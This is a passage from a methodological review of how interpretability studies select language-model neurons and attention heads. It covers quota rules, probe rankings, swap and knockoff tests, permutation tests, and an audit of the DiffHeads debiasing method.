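LAPE uses a quota rule, which selects a fixed share of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which uses LAPE as a baseline, reports 4,587 LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,962 in SmolLM3-3B. The first model has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons and the second has 36 layers of 11,008, so both counts are 1% of the total, rounded down (calculated). The rule would have returned the same numbers if language made no difference to any neuron.

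If the language labels were shuffled, so that only sampling noise separated the languages, the rule would select the neurons that are hardly ever active unless it included an activity filter. When a neuron's share of activity in each language deviates from the average by a small relative amount ε, its entropy falls short of the maximum by about half the average of ε². In a sample of 100,000 tokens per language, the deviation is about 0.5% for a neuron active on a quarter of tokens and about 10% for one active on a thousandth, which makes the second neuron's shortfall over 300 times as large.

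The filter prevents this, but it does not make the count informative. If language made no difference, the same 5% or so of neurons would be above the 95th percentile in every language. A 5% quota would keep them all and assign each one to all 21 languages (calculated, assuming the percentile is taken over all neurons and languages). In Llama-3.1-8B with a 1% quota, however, Swedish and Danish share about three quarters of their neurons, while Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan share few with languages written in Latin script. The quota fixes the number of neurons but not this pattern, so the pattern is evidence of specialisation.

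LAPE also depends on where one measures the activation. In these models, each neuron computes a gate value and a second value and outputs their product. The gate is positive about 25% of the time, and its rate in the most active language is about three times its rate in the least active one. The product is positive about 50% of the time in every language. With seven languages, the maximum entropy is 1.9459. The calculated entropy is 1.83 for a neuron active on 45% of tokens in one language and 15% in the other six. It rises to 1.9458 if those rates are 52% and 50%, so the ranking then depends on tiny differences.

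The 2026 paper measured the consequences by replacing the activations of each language's neurons with their average in the other languages, then dividing the damage to the target language by the damage to the others. For LAPE in Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio fell from 22.8 when the neurons were chosen at the gate to 4.5 when they were chosen at the product, with the intervention at the gate in both cases. For a variant of LAPE that also rewards a high maximum rate, the ratio fell from 126 to 13.3.

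The paper's own method compares the whole distribution of activations in each language, including negative values. It measures how much the distributions overlap and splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least. It then keeps the 1% of neurons with the smallest remaining overlap, so it is also a quota rule. Its ratio fell only from 274 to 194 when the measuring place changed in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE and the new method both selected 989 single-language neurons, which had a ratio of 203. The other 3,598 neurons on LAPE's list, more than three quarters of it, were much less specific, with a ratio of 5.

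A strict control also supports the new method's choice of neurons. The method selects neurons whose activations differ strongly between languages, so replacing those activations with an average from other languages changes them a lot, and a large change might do damage in any neuron. The paper therefore changed the activations of random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the model's average loss per token in the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. Changing the random neurons also harmed the other languages as much as the target.

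### Heads from which a probe can read the answer

Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make a model more truthful, selects heads by probe accuracy. Tallini and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline. They trained a separate probe for each head on half of the examples and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Their version uses a quota rule, steering the *K* heads with the highest average accuracy.

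The accuracies carry information, and shuffled labels are an easy null to beat. With 1,024 test examples and 1,024 heads, the 41 best heads would score between about 53% and 55% on shuffled labels (calculated, assuming independent heads). Probes on a real property often score far higher, but they do so in many heads. Tallini and colleagues plotted the accuracies for three models and three properties (toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy) and found high values spread broadly over heads and layers.

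When most heads do well, chance can largely determine which ones make a top-*K* list. If every head had a true accuracy of 90%, the best 41 would still score between about 92% and 93% on 1,024 examples, and a different set of examples would produce a different 41 (calculated). The apparent gaps would be smaller in practice, because all the probes are tested on the same texts and tend to make the same mistakes. Equal accuracy across heads would be a better null than shuffled labels, and one could test it by checking whether the ranking repeats on new examples.

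Tallini and colleagues also suggest distrusting the ranking because probe accuracy measures how well a property can be detected in a head's output, while steering depends on how strongly the head writes that property into the residual stream. Their own word-list score is high in only a few heads. In their tests, steering by probe accuracy reduced positive sentiment by 30% to 73%, but it reduced toxicity by 57% in one model and raised it by 38% and 10% in the other two. Comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of head choice, because they also differ in how they steer and in the range of strengths tried.

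Tallini and colleagues select heads that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a model with 6,080 heads, this rule selected between 166 and 186, whereas about 138 would pass if the scores were normally distributed (calculated). As with the smaller models, a skewed distribution could explain the excess. They compared their heads with heads chosen by two other methods, but not with random heads. It would be easy to measure the null pass rate directly by scoring the heads against a list of unrelated words, such as kitchen vocabulary, and counting how many pass.

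### Ties in a top-ten list

Some methods extract a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to preserve a behaviour, and then rank the heads within it. Sheng and Fu studied small transformers trained to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check (*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, 2026). Each model has 1,024 heads. A head's routing score is the number of the circuit's attention connections that run through it, and the rule selects the ten heads with the highest scores for each of nine tasks.

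The rule always selects its full quota of heads, so Sheng and Fu tested which heads it selected. They intervened on every head separately and listed the 100 with the largest effect on each task. If the routing scores were uninformative, 8.79 of the 90 selections would be on these lists on average. The actual number ranged from 31 to 46, depending on the model and the type of intervention. Routing scores clearly contain some information about effects, although roughly half to two-thirds of the selections were outside the top 100.

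The chance figure is probably too low, because the selected heads are concentrated in a few layers. If heads in those layers generally have larger effects, random heads from the same layers would match more often. The 90 selections are also not independent, since the same head can be selected for several tasks.

The same top-ten rule gave a misleading result in a comparison between an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Sheng and Fu measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten (calculated). But many heads had the same routing score, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which is the same in both models. If 50 heads are tied, the program will pick the first ten in both models, even if the models are unrelated. With random tie-breaking, the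 overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head. When Sheng and Fu ranked heads by measured effect in another pair of such models, the overlap was 0.006, about the same as for random lists.

Lists can also agree because there are few candidates to choose from. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from each of two models, an ordinary one and one with most weights at zero. They compared the top ten groups of connections, where a group contains all connections between similar kinds of components. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80. Ten groups chosen at random from the candidates overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the model with most weights at zero and by about 0.60 in the ordinary model, so the same overlap was much better evidence of repeatability in the ordinary model. The order of the groups, which comparing top-ten sets doesn't measure, also repeated better than chance in both models.

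### Pass rates of the published rules

| Rule | Null | What passes | Basis | What the researchers did about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the margin, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% (*Characterize Then Distill*) | Prose positions with a random letter as the answer | 591 of 1,600 heads | Measured | Subtracted the effect at these positions; tested sets by removal and transplant |
| Alignment with a fixed direction, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% (same paper) | Nothing to find | At least one head in 800 of 800 trials | Measured | Abandoned the score |
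| Significant bend and a rise above 0.1 (*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*) | Straight trend plus noise | Unknown for the full rule | Not measured | Treated the test as screening; relied on the size of the rise and on repetition |
| Four steps ending in the top 2,500 (Zhao and colleagues) | Shuffled labels, independent neurons | None in about 95% of cases | Calculated | Included a significance test before the quota |
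| The same | Prompt collections that differ only in style | Probably the full 2,500 | Prediction, untested | Excluded neurons that also respond to exam questions |
| Lowest 1% by LAPE | Any, if enough neurons pass the activity filter | 4,587 of 458,752 neurons | Calculated | Gurgurov and colleagues filtered by activity and tested steering |
| Lowest 1% by overlap between languages (*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*) | Any | 1% of neurons | Calculated | Compared with random neurons from the same layers, moved equally far |
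| Top *K* by probe accuracy (Inference-Time Intervention) | Any | *K* heads | Calculated | Tallini and colleagues compared it with their own rule at the same *K* |
| Mean plus two standard deviations (Tallini and colleagues) | Normal scores unrelated to the property | 23 of 1,024 heads | Calculated | Compared steering with heads chosen by two other methods |
| Top ten by routing score (Sheng and Fu) | Any | Ten heads per task | Calculated | Checked against measured effects; randomised ties |

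## What does exchanging the two conditions reveal?

Many selection rules compare two conditions, such as harmful and harmless requests, and keep the components that score higher in one of them. An easy way to check such a rule is to swap the conditions and apply it again. If a rule selects 40 "harm heads" but also selects 38 "harmlessness heads" after the swap, the 40 are much weaker evidence that the model has heads specific to harm.

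This check is a swap test, and it has five steps:

1. Fix the score, the selection rule, the threshold and any limit on the size of the set.
2. Run the rule with condition A as the target and condition B as the control. The result is the forward set.
3. Exchange A and B, change nothing else, and run the rule again. The result is the reversed set.
4. Compare the number of components in the two sets.
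5. Intervene on each set, using fresh prompts, and compare the effects on the behaviour.

The counts in step 4 show whether the rule selects more components in the intended direction than in the opposite one. The interventions in step 5 show whether the forward set has an effect that the reversed set lacks.

"Swap" also has other meanings in this literature. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) replaces the attention patterns of one checkpoint (a saved stage of a model's training) with those of another. *No Free Swap* (2026) exchanges attention heads between layers, and *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) exchanges activations between bright and dim events in a particle detector. These experiments exchange parts of a computation to learn what the parts do, whereas a swap test exchanges the roles of two sets of data and doesn't change the network until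 the last step.

### The reversed count as an estimate of false positives

Suppose 200 people each give two unlabelled glasses of cola a score out of ten, and 30 of them score the left glass at least two points higher than the right. If both glasses hold the same cola, about 30 people should also score the right glass at least two points higher. The number who prefer the right glass by that margin therefore estimates how many prefer the left one by chance.

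The same reasoning works for attention heads if each head's score is its value under A minus its value under B. It requires that heads unrelated to the difference between A and B are as likely to have a score of +*x* as −*x*.

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, turned this idea into a procedure with a guarantee for finding which of many variables affect an outcome, such as which HIV mutations cause drug resistance. For each variable, they construct an artificial copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other variables but no effect of its own. They then put the originals and the knockoffs into one regression. A variable's score is positive if the original enters the model before its knockoff and negative if the knockoff enters first. The earlier the first of the two enters, the larger the score's absolute value. If a variable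 has no effect, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

At a threshold *t*, the estimated share of false positives among the selected variables is

(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) / (number of scores at or above *t*).

The procedure uses the smallest threshold at which this estimate is within a chosen limit. Barber and Candès proved that this also keeps the false discovery rate within the limit in a linear model with normally distributed noise.

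Here is an invented example with attention heads:

| Threshold | Heads favouring A by at least this much | Heads favouring B by at least this much | Estimated share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | 47 | 48/120 = 40% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 11 | 12/60 = 20% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 3 | 4/40 = 10% |
| 0.4 | 15 | 1 | 2/15 = 13% |

If these are the only candidate thresholds and the limit is 10%, the procedure sets the threshold at 0.3 and selects 40 heads, of which about four are presumably false positives.

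The added 1 matters most for short lists. Without it, the estimated false positive share would be zero if a single head passed and none passed with the conditions exchanged. Adding the 1 means that at least ten heads must pass for the estimate to reach 10%, and at least twenty for it to reach 5% (calculated). According to *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026), the guarantee for finite samples generally requires the 1.

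The reversed count, unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, needs no p-values because it uses the data to estimate how scores behave under the null. *Optimal Rates and Tradeoffs in Multiple Testing* (2017) explains that this works when the null is nearly symmetric and real effects push scores upwards. The reversed count can reveal a badly chosen null when Benjamini–Hochberg does not. In *Characterize Then Distill*, 309 heads passed in one direction at the prose positions and 282 passed in the other, so the estimated share of false positives is (282 + 1)/309, or 92% (calculated).

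### When chance favours one direction

Removing a head tends to do more harm than good, so ablation effects are not symmetric around zero, even for heads drawn at random. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the average effect of randomly drawn heads on a copying task was 0.029, and the middle 90% of the 1,000 draws lay between −0.033 and 0.113. About 50 draws were therefore above 0.113, and probably very few were below −0.113. If none were, the knockoff estimate would be 1/50, or 2% (calculated), even though every draw on the list was random.

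Comparing two tasks reduces this problem. When the paper subtracted the effect on an arithmetic task from the effect on copying, the middle 90% of random draws ran from −0.130 to 0.163, which is much closer to symmetric around zero. The five selected heads had beaten every random draw on copying alone, but their difference between the two tasks was 0.139, which is inside that range. The paper therefore calls its evidence that these heads are specific to copying suggestive rather than conclusive.

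Subtraction can still give asymmetric results. If the scores on task A have a wider spread, a head that matters equally for everything will have a larger raw effect on A and will appear only in the forward set. Standardising the scores within each condition should help.

The estimate can fail even if every head's score is symmetric under the null. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) describes how noise shared by many scores can push them together to the positive side, giving many apparent discoveries and few negative scores to judge them against. This could easily happen with attention heads, because researchers score all of them on the same prompts. *A New Procedure for Controlling False Discovery Rate in Large-Scale t-tests* (2020) also uses the negative scores to judge the positive ones. Its guarantee is exact only for symmetric and independent data, and is otherwise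 approximate and needs large samples.

Knockoffs avoid the problem because their construction makes the signs independent coin tosses for variables without an effect, however poor the score is. *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) scores the variables with a neural network that receives the originals and knockoffs in random order. The limit on false discoveries then holds whatever the network has learned, although a bad network will find few real effects.

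The control in a swap test, B, is usually a real condition, unlike a knockoff, which is a dummy variable. Some heads may really respond to B, and they inflate the reversed count. A high reversed count can therefore mean either that most heads in the forward set were selected by chance or that different heads respond to each condition.

### DiffHeads

The most thorough swap test of a published method concerns DiffHeads, which aims to make chat models less biased by switching off a few attention heads. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) observe that a model asked whether men or women are more trustworthy will often pick one if it has to answer directly, but will more often decline to choose if told to think step by step. They suggest that a small group of "bias heads" is active when the model answers directly and largely inactive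 when it thinks step by step.

Their method, which later appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, has four steps:

1. Put the same questions to the model in both styles, and have an automatic detector label each answer fair or unfair.
2. Score each head separately on the fair and the unfair answers. The score measures how strongly the head's output points in the average direction of the answer's first few tokens, relative to other heads in its layer.
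3. Select the heads that are in the top *k* for unfair answers but not in the top *k* for fair answers.
4. Set the output of those heads to zero while the model writes.

For single questions answered directly, removing the selected heads cut the share of unfair answers from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing random heads instead gave 68.1% and 27.7%. Another language model judged the answers, and the 2025 preprint reports no check of this judge against human ratings. Llama also lost 6.7 points on a general knowledge test and 4.2 on a maths test, although the abstract describes the model's usefulness as unharmed.

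The preprint includes an early experiment that resembles a swap test. Han and colleagues looked only at the last layer of Qwen and used attention scores to select heads in both directions. Under direct answering, removing the "unfair" heads changed the unfairness measure by up to 18 points, while removing the same number of "fair" heads changed it by at most 2. With step-by-step prompts, the figures were 60 and 7. This is evidence that the two groups of heads differ. But they measured the absolute size of the change, and they describe the large changes as increases in unfairness, whereas removing heads that cause bias should have reduced it.

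### What the number of selected heads can show

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, reproduced the method on the same two models and ran the swap test on the whole network. Han and colleagues do not give a value for *k*, so Alam chose 20. In each model, 10 of the top 20 heads for unfair answers were not in the top 20 for fair ones.

The reversed set also contains 10 heads. The two counts are always equal because both directions start with 20 heads and discard the same shared ones. The knockoff formula would give 11/10, or 110%, which provides no information about these particular heads.

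The two rankings are clearly related, because only 10 heads are left. Qwen has 784 heads, so two unrelated rankings would leave 20 − 400/784, or about 19.5 heads (calculated).

But two noisy copies of a single ranking, with no head specific to unfair answers, would also leave 10 heads at a correlation of 0.85 (calculated, assuming normal scores), so the count cannot rule out this explanation. Alam's other measurements rule it out. Alam computed the gap between each head's unfair and fair scores on two separate halves of the data, and the gap's estimated reliability was 0.950 in Qwen and 0.959 in Llama, where 1 would mean no noise. In Qwen, shuffling the labels reduced that reliability to almost zero.

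The heads therefore score differently on the fair and unfair answers, and the difference repeats. But it could come from any difference between the two sets of answers, including their length, their wording and the prompts that produced them, and neither the count nor the reliability can show which one is responsible.

The location of the heads did not match the original account either. Han and colleagues expected bias heads in the last layer. Alam computed eight versions of the map, varying the model, the scoring details and the labelling rules. None showed the heads concentrated in late layers.

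### Removing the forward and reversed sets

Alam tested the effect of removing heads on 80 new questions covering eight pairs of social groups and ten traits. Rules labelled an answer unfair if it committed to one group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise. Both models showed the difference in behaviour that motivated DiffHeads. On the questions used for choosing heads, the share of unfair answers fell from 80% with direct answers to 23% with step-by-step reasoning in Qwen, and from 78% to 17% in Llama.

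The score compares each head with a reference direction, but the original paper does not specify which layer the direction should come from. Alam tried the final layer and the head's own layer, and the two selections shared only two or three heads out of ten. The table shows how many answers changed when Alam removed each set of heads.

| Model | Reference direction | Forward set: became fair / became unfair | Reversed set: became fair / became unfair |
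|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 1 / 2 | 0 / 8 |
| Qwen | Head's own layer | 0 / 8 | 1 / 8 |
| Llama | Head's own layer | 3 / 11 | 0 / 13 |
| Llama | Final layer | Excluded | 0 / 16 |

In all seven usable runs, more answers became unfair than became fair. There was room for improvement, since Qwen gave 61 unfair answers and 19 fair ones before any intervention. If the 66% reduction that Han and colleagues report had carried over, removing the forward set would have turned about 40 of those 61 answers fair. Removing it turned one answer fair with one reference direction and none with the other.

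The reversed set turned refusals into commitments. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all eight changes in the first row would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. For the 13 changes in Llama, it is 0.0002. Alam combined the two into p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other two selections gave a similar result. The audit's 80 questions were therefore enough to detect an effect.

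Only the first row clearly supports Alam's initial contrast between a reversed set that works and a forward set that doesn't. In the second row, the two sets have almost the same effect. In the third, Alam's test finds a significant shift for the reversed set and not for the forward set, but the two results, 3/11 and 0/13, do not differ significantly from each other (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.22, calculated treating every changed answer as independent). Alam concludes that the score probably carries information about refusing to answer, rather than separating heads that cause bias from heads that prevent it. This is plausible because almost any "fair" answer under these rules is a refusal to choose.

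### Random heads can do the same

The p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ comes from comparing the altered model with the original one. The evidence is much weaker when the reversed set is compared with other sets of ten heads.

Alam also removed ten random sets per model, matched to the forward set by layer. Alam discarded one Qwen set because removing it left 54 of the 80 answers unclassifiable. With the other nine, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64.1% to 100%, compared with 76.2% in the unaltered model. In Llama, eight usable sets gave a range of 60.3% to 88.6%. A study that used only one random set could therefore have found a large fall in unfairness, a large rise, or almost no change.

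In Qwen, the result for the reversed set that Alam first tested lies well inside the random range. Alam gives the details of each random set only for an earlier version of the labelling rules. Under those rules, removing the reversed set eliminated 9 of the 19 refusals, while removing three of the nine random sets turned 12, 16 and 19 refusals into commitments. The reversed set's effect in Qwen is real, but nothing suggests that the score was needed to find heads with such an effect. In Llama, the result for the reversed set was outside the random range, which is better evidence. But even if it beat all eight random sets, the p-value could not be lower than 1/9, or 0.11 (calculated).

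Alam notes that the selected sets always moved answers towards unfairness, while the random sets moved them in both directions. This is weak evidence too, because six of the nine usable random sets in Qwen also moved answers towards unfairness. If each selected set had a two-thirds chance of doing so, all seven would move answers that way about 6% of the time. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they are not.

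### An improvement that may be broken output

Alam excluded one run that seemed to support DiffHeads, under a rule of excluding any run with more than 20% unclassifiable answers. In that run, removing the forward set chosen with the final-layer direction in Llama lowered the share of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, from 70.8% to 58.2%. But 25 of the 80 answers were unclassifiable, and the 58.2% refers only to the other 55. Counting all 25 as unfair would make the share 71%, about the same as before the intervention, while counting none of them as unfair would make it 40% (both calculated).

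Alam attributes the fall to broken output. The run can't count as an improvement, but it is less clear that the text was broken. Alam's automatic screen for garbled text flagged only one of the 80 answers, although it misses small errors. In a separate sample that Alam labelled by hand, the rules had failed to classify 11 answers, but Alam could read 8 of them as a commitment or a refusal.

An earlier test on Qwen with 100 different questions gives a clearer example. Removing one random set of heads reduced the number of unfair answers from 98 to 80, but 18 of the other 20 answers were unclassifiable. Among the answers that the rules could classify, 97.6% were still unfair. The screen flagged 34 of the altered model's answers, mostly for doubled words such as "the the", and none of the original model's. A measure that rewards a model for not committing to a group also rewards garbled answers,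 and the apparent improvement disappeared when Alam left those answers out.

### The correlation with response length

Before running these tests, Alam thought the score might measure answer length, because picking a group takes a few words, while declining to pick one usually takes a sentence or two. Alam made a second map of the heads from the same scores, comparing long answers with short ones and ignoring whether they were fair. The correlation between the two maps was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. In Qwen, nine of the ten heads most strongly linked to unfair answers were also among the ten most strongly linked to short ones.

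Apart from a drop caused by losing some examples, the correlation hardly changed when Alam scored only the first 12 tokens of every answer. It was also strong among direct answers alone. But all of these checks used data in which unfair answers were nearly always short, so none of them could separate the two explanations.

Alam then changed the length of the answers directly. Qwen answered the same 60 questions under four prompts: the two original ones, one asking for a detailed explanation, and one asking for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data lacked. The ten heads stayed the same.

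With all four prompts pooled, the correlation between the heads' score and length was still −0.758. Within each prompt, it was −0.68 for direct answers, −0.28 for detailed explanations, −0.03 for short sentences and +0.22 for step-by-step reasoning. The score correlated positively with the unfair label under all four prompts. For the short sentences, which averaged ten tokens, length explained 1% of the variation in the score, yet the score's correlation with the label was about 0.7.

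The score still distinguished fair from unfair answers when length barely varied. This is stronger evidence against the length hypothesis than a low correlation with length among answers of similar length, which would not refute it alone. After Alam's statistical adjustments, scores were high for the prompts with the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) but low for those in between (about 165), whereas a length effect would make scores rise or fall steadily with length. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in scores, more than length or the fairness label did.

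Ruling out length does not show that the heads respond to bias. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the unfair label coincided with the presence of a group's name, partly because the rules can call an answer unfair only if it names a group. The heads might respond to the bias or to the name, and these data can't distinguish the two.

A swap test can't distinguish a head that responds to fairness from one that responds only to group names. Exchanging fair and unfair answers also exchanges answers that don't name a group for answers that do, so a head that responds only to names will still appear in one set and not the other. A swap test can show that a rule works equally well in both directions, but when it works better in one, a further experiment is needed to find which difference between the conditions is responsible. Alam suggests using the same prompt for both kinds of answers, or measuring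 the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers instead of letting it write freely.

### How far the audit reaches

Alam chose the heads from 60 questions, while Han and colleagues collected 2,516. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the reliability of Alam's map was above 0.95 and the preprint's own timing test used only 100 responses. Alam also compressed both models to 4 bits per weight and did not measure how this affected the scores.

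The labelling also has limits. It agreed with Alam's own judgement on 87% of 120 sampled answers, and no second person checked that judgement. The rules use only the first 250 characters of an answer, and agreement was lower for longer answers (70%, against 91% for shorter ones). This matters because removing the forward set more than doubled the average answer length. Alam's corrections make the forward set look slightly worse, but they rest on very few hand-labelled long answers.

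The most serious limit is that Alam may not have removed the same heads as Han and colleagues. The preprint leaves *k* and the reference direction open. Its equation selects the top *k* heads from a single ranking, but its text and a figure describe the difference between two lists. Alam followed the text and did not check the result against the original code. Alam's own two versions had only two or three heads in common, so a third could easily select different heads again. The audit is therefore good evidence that the published description does not reliably identify heads whose removal reduces bias, but weaker evidence that the original experiments were wrong. A direct test of those experiments would run the original code with its own settings and remove the reversed set as well as the forward one.

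## What should a permutation test shuffle, and which steps must it repeat?

A swap test exchanges two conditions once, throughout the data, whereas a permutation test shuffles labels or scores at random hundreds or thousands of times to find out how large a result can get by chance.

### The algorithm

Suppose a head is more active on four harmful requests than on four harmless ones. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight requests harmful. If the labels are unrelated to the head's activity, each of the 70 is equally likely to give the largest difference. If the real labels give the largest difference, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014.

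With 20 requests of each kind, there are 138 billion ways, so researchers sample them:

1. Choose a statistic, a number that should be large if the claim is true.
2. State what is exchangeable under the null, meaning which items could trade places without making the data any more or less likely.
3. Shuffle those items at random and recompute the statistic. Do this *B* times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data) / (*B* + 1).

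In this formula, which Méloux and colleagues also used, the added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones. Under the null, the real result is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 results. It therefore comes first with probability 1/(*B* + 1), and no smaller p-value is justified.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2, because the choice of what to shuffle determines the hypothesis.

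| Items shuffled | What the null says | Why an irrelevant head might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt labels | The head treats both kinds of prompt alike | The prompts also differ in wording or length |
| Scores across heads | Two rankings of the heads are unrelated | Both rankings favour the same layers |
| Attention across token positions | The head attends without regard to position or content | The head attends to the start of every prompt |

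### Attention shuffled over token positions

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) shuffle token positions to decide which layers to steer. They look for the direction in a model's activations that represents a concept, such as a fear of marriage, by comparing prompts with and without a prefix that tells the model to act as someone with that fear. They assume the concept is active where tokens near the end of the prompt attend strongly to the prefix.

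For each head and prompt, the test sums the attention from one late token to the prefix. It then shuffles that token's attention values over the earlier positions 500 times and assesses significance at the 0.01 level. The shuffle leaves out the first token of the prompt, which tends to attract attention whatever that token is. The p-value lacks the added 1, but this hardly affects the false positive rate, which under this null is 1.0% or 1.2%, depending on whether a p-value of exactly 0.01 counts (calculated).

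The test's weak point is its null, which describes a head that distributes its attention without regard to position or content. Trained heads don't do that, and many attend to recent tokens, punctuation or the beginning of the text. Rejecting this null shows that a head attends more to the place where the prefix is, which could also be true of a head that doesn't respond to marriage. A neutral prefix of the same length in the same place would be a more informative comparison.

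The test can also miss the most relevant heads. Suppose the prefix fills 10 of the 30 shuffled positions. A head that attends only to the word "marriage" gets a p-value of 0.33, because a third of the shuffles put its one large value in the prefix. If the head divides its attention equally between two prefix tokens, the p-value is 0.10. With three tokens it is 0.03, and with four it is below 0.01 (all calculated).

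Selecting layers also requires a rule for combining results across heads. If one significant head out of 32 were enough, and the heads were independent, 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5% of layers would pass by chance on any one prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues use a safer rule, ranking layers by the number of significant results averaged over heads and prompts. False positives then add about the same small amount to every layer's average and have little effect on the ranking.

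The ranking does contain information. In a test on 25 concepts, steering the highest-ranked layers succeeded far more often than steering the lowest-ranked ones. But steering worked best on the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, when applied to all the layers, and on the larger model when applied to about 70 of its 80 layers. The paper's main result for Llama-3.1-8B is that about 95% of 512 concepts could be steered, compared with less than half for earlier methods. That result comes from runs that steered every layer except the first, so it does not depend on the permutation test.

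### Scores shuffled across heads

*Borrowed Geometry* shuffles scores across the 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. As described earlier, four heads that mattered in ablations on tasks without language all ranked in the top 38 for copying text. If the two measurements are unrelated, the four heads are like four cards drawn from a pack of 192 in which 38 are marked. The first is marked with probability 38/192, the second with probability 37/191, and so on:

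P(all four marked) = (38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) = 0.0013.

This is a hypergeometric probability, which describes the number of marked items in a draw without replacement. For a statistic this simple, the formula gives the same answer as an unlimited number of shuffles.

The result depends heavily on where the list ends. The four heads rank 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st. A top-15 list contains only one of them, and at least one of four random heads would be on it with probability 0.28. A top-31 list contains all four, and four random heads would all be on it with probability 0.0006. The evidence therefore supports the claim that all four heads copy text fairly strongly, but not that they are among the very best copying heads.

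The paper says that its cut-off, 1.5 times the average copying score, was fixed beforehand. Its more cautious p-value of 0.0133, which allows for a free choice among three scores and three list lengths (30, 38 and 50), is easy to approximate. Four heads that are all in the top 30 are also in the top 50, so the chance that all four make at least one of the lists is just the chance that they make the longest, 0.0042. Allowing a choice among three unrelated scores roughly triples that, to 0.0126 (calculated).

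Even this more cautious test leaves out part of the selection, because it holds the four named heads fixed and excludes the fifth, which missed the list. The probability that at least four of five heads reach the top 50 on at least one of three unrelated scores is about 0.05 (calculated). Readers who accept that the score and cut-off were fixed in advance can use the paper's figure for five heads, 0.006, but the result is borderline for anyone who doubts it.

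The shuffle also ignores layers. Three of the four heads are in layer 27, and if heads in that layer tend to score high on both measurements, the overlap could be due more to the layer than to the individual heads. Shuffling within layers would control for this. The paper ran a related check in layer 26, on a robot-control task, and found that removing heads with higher copying scores did *less* damage (rank correlation 0.37, p = 0.039).

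### The best of a thousand heads

If 1,024 people each guess the outcomes of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. That record looks remarkable only if you don't know about the other 1,023 people. Similarly, if 1,024 attention heads had independent, normally distributed scores that meant nothing, the highest score would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

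Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, faced this problem when searching Mistral-7B for locations that represent demographic groups in line with their real opinions. For pairs of groups, such as Democrats aged 18–29 and Republicans of the same age, Robbani measured how much their answers differ in Pew surveys and how much the model's activations at each location differ when a prompt describes them. A location's score is the rank correlation between these two differences across pairs. The search covered 1,089 candidate locations, including 1,024 heads, and six families of groups, each defined by two attributes.

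The remedy is to compare the best real score with the best scores from shuffled data:

1. Shuffle the names of the groups in the survey distances.
2. Recalculate the scores of all 1,024 heads.
3. Record only the highest score.
4. Repeat 2,000 times.

On shuffled data, the best head's average score ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across families, and the 95th percentile of the best score ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. The best real scores were higher in all six families. The p-values were below 0.0005 in four families and were 0.0025 and 0.0155 in the other two.

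This max-statistic test accounts for heads that behave alike. Each shuffle rescores every head on the same data, so similar heads still get similar scores and don't count as separate chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction counts every head separately, so it can be stricter than necessary.

Shuffling groups is also better than shuffling distances. The 18 groups give 153 distances, and each group appears in 17 of them, so the distances are not independent. Shuffling the distances individually would put the 95th percentile of the best score at 0.32 or less (calculated), even if all 1,024 heads were independent, which is below every value Robbani found.

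With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest valid p-value is 1/1,001, so no head can be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads. Robbani used 1,000 shuffles but reports that a single head, number 16 in layer 11, is significant in all six families after this correction. About 20,500 shuffles would be needed for any head to pass at 5%.

The max-statistic results still support most of the claim. The head scores between 0.47 and 0.67 in five families, above the highest 95th percentile. For groups defined by race and religion, it scores 0.33, just below the lowest 95th percentile, so it fails there. The head's scores need a correction for the search because, as Robbani says, the head first attracted attention by recurring in top-ten lists from the same data.

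### How large the effect is

Even a significant maximum score is exaggerated, as is any score measured on the data used to select the component. Robbani therefore chose the head on three wordings of the prompt and estimated its correlation on a fourth, and separately chose it on half of the groups and estimated its correlation on the other half.

| Groups defined by | Best head, same data | New wording | New groups |
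|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
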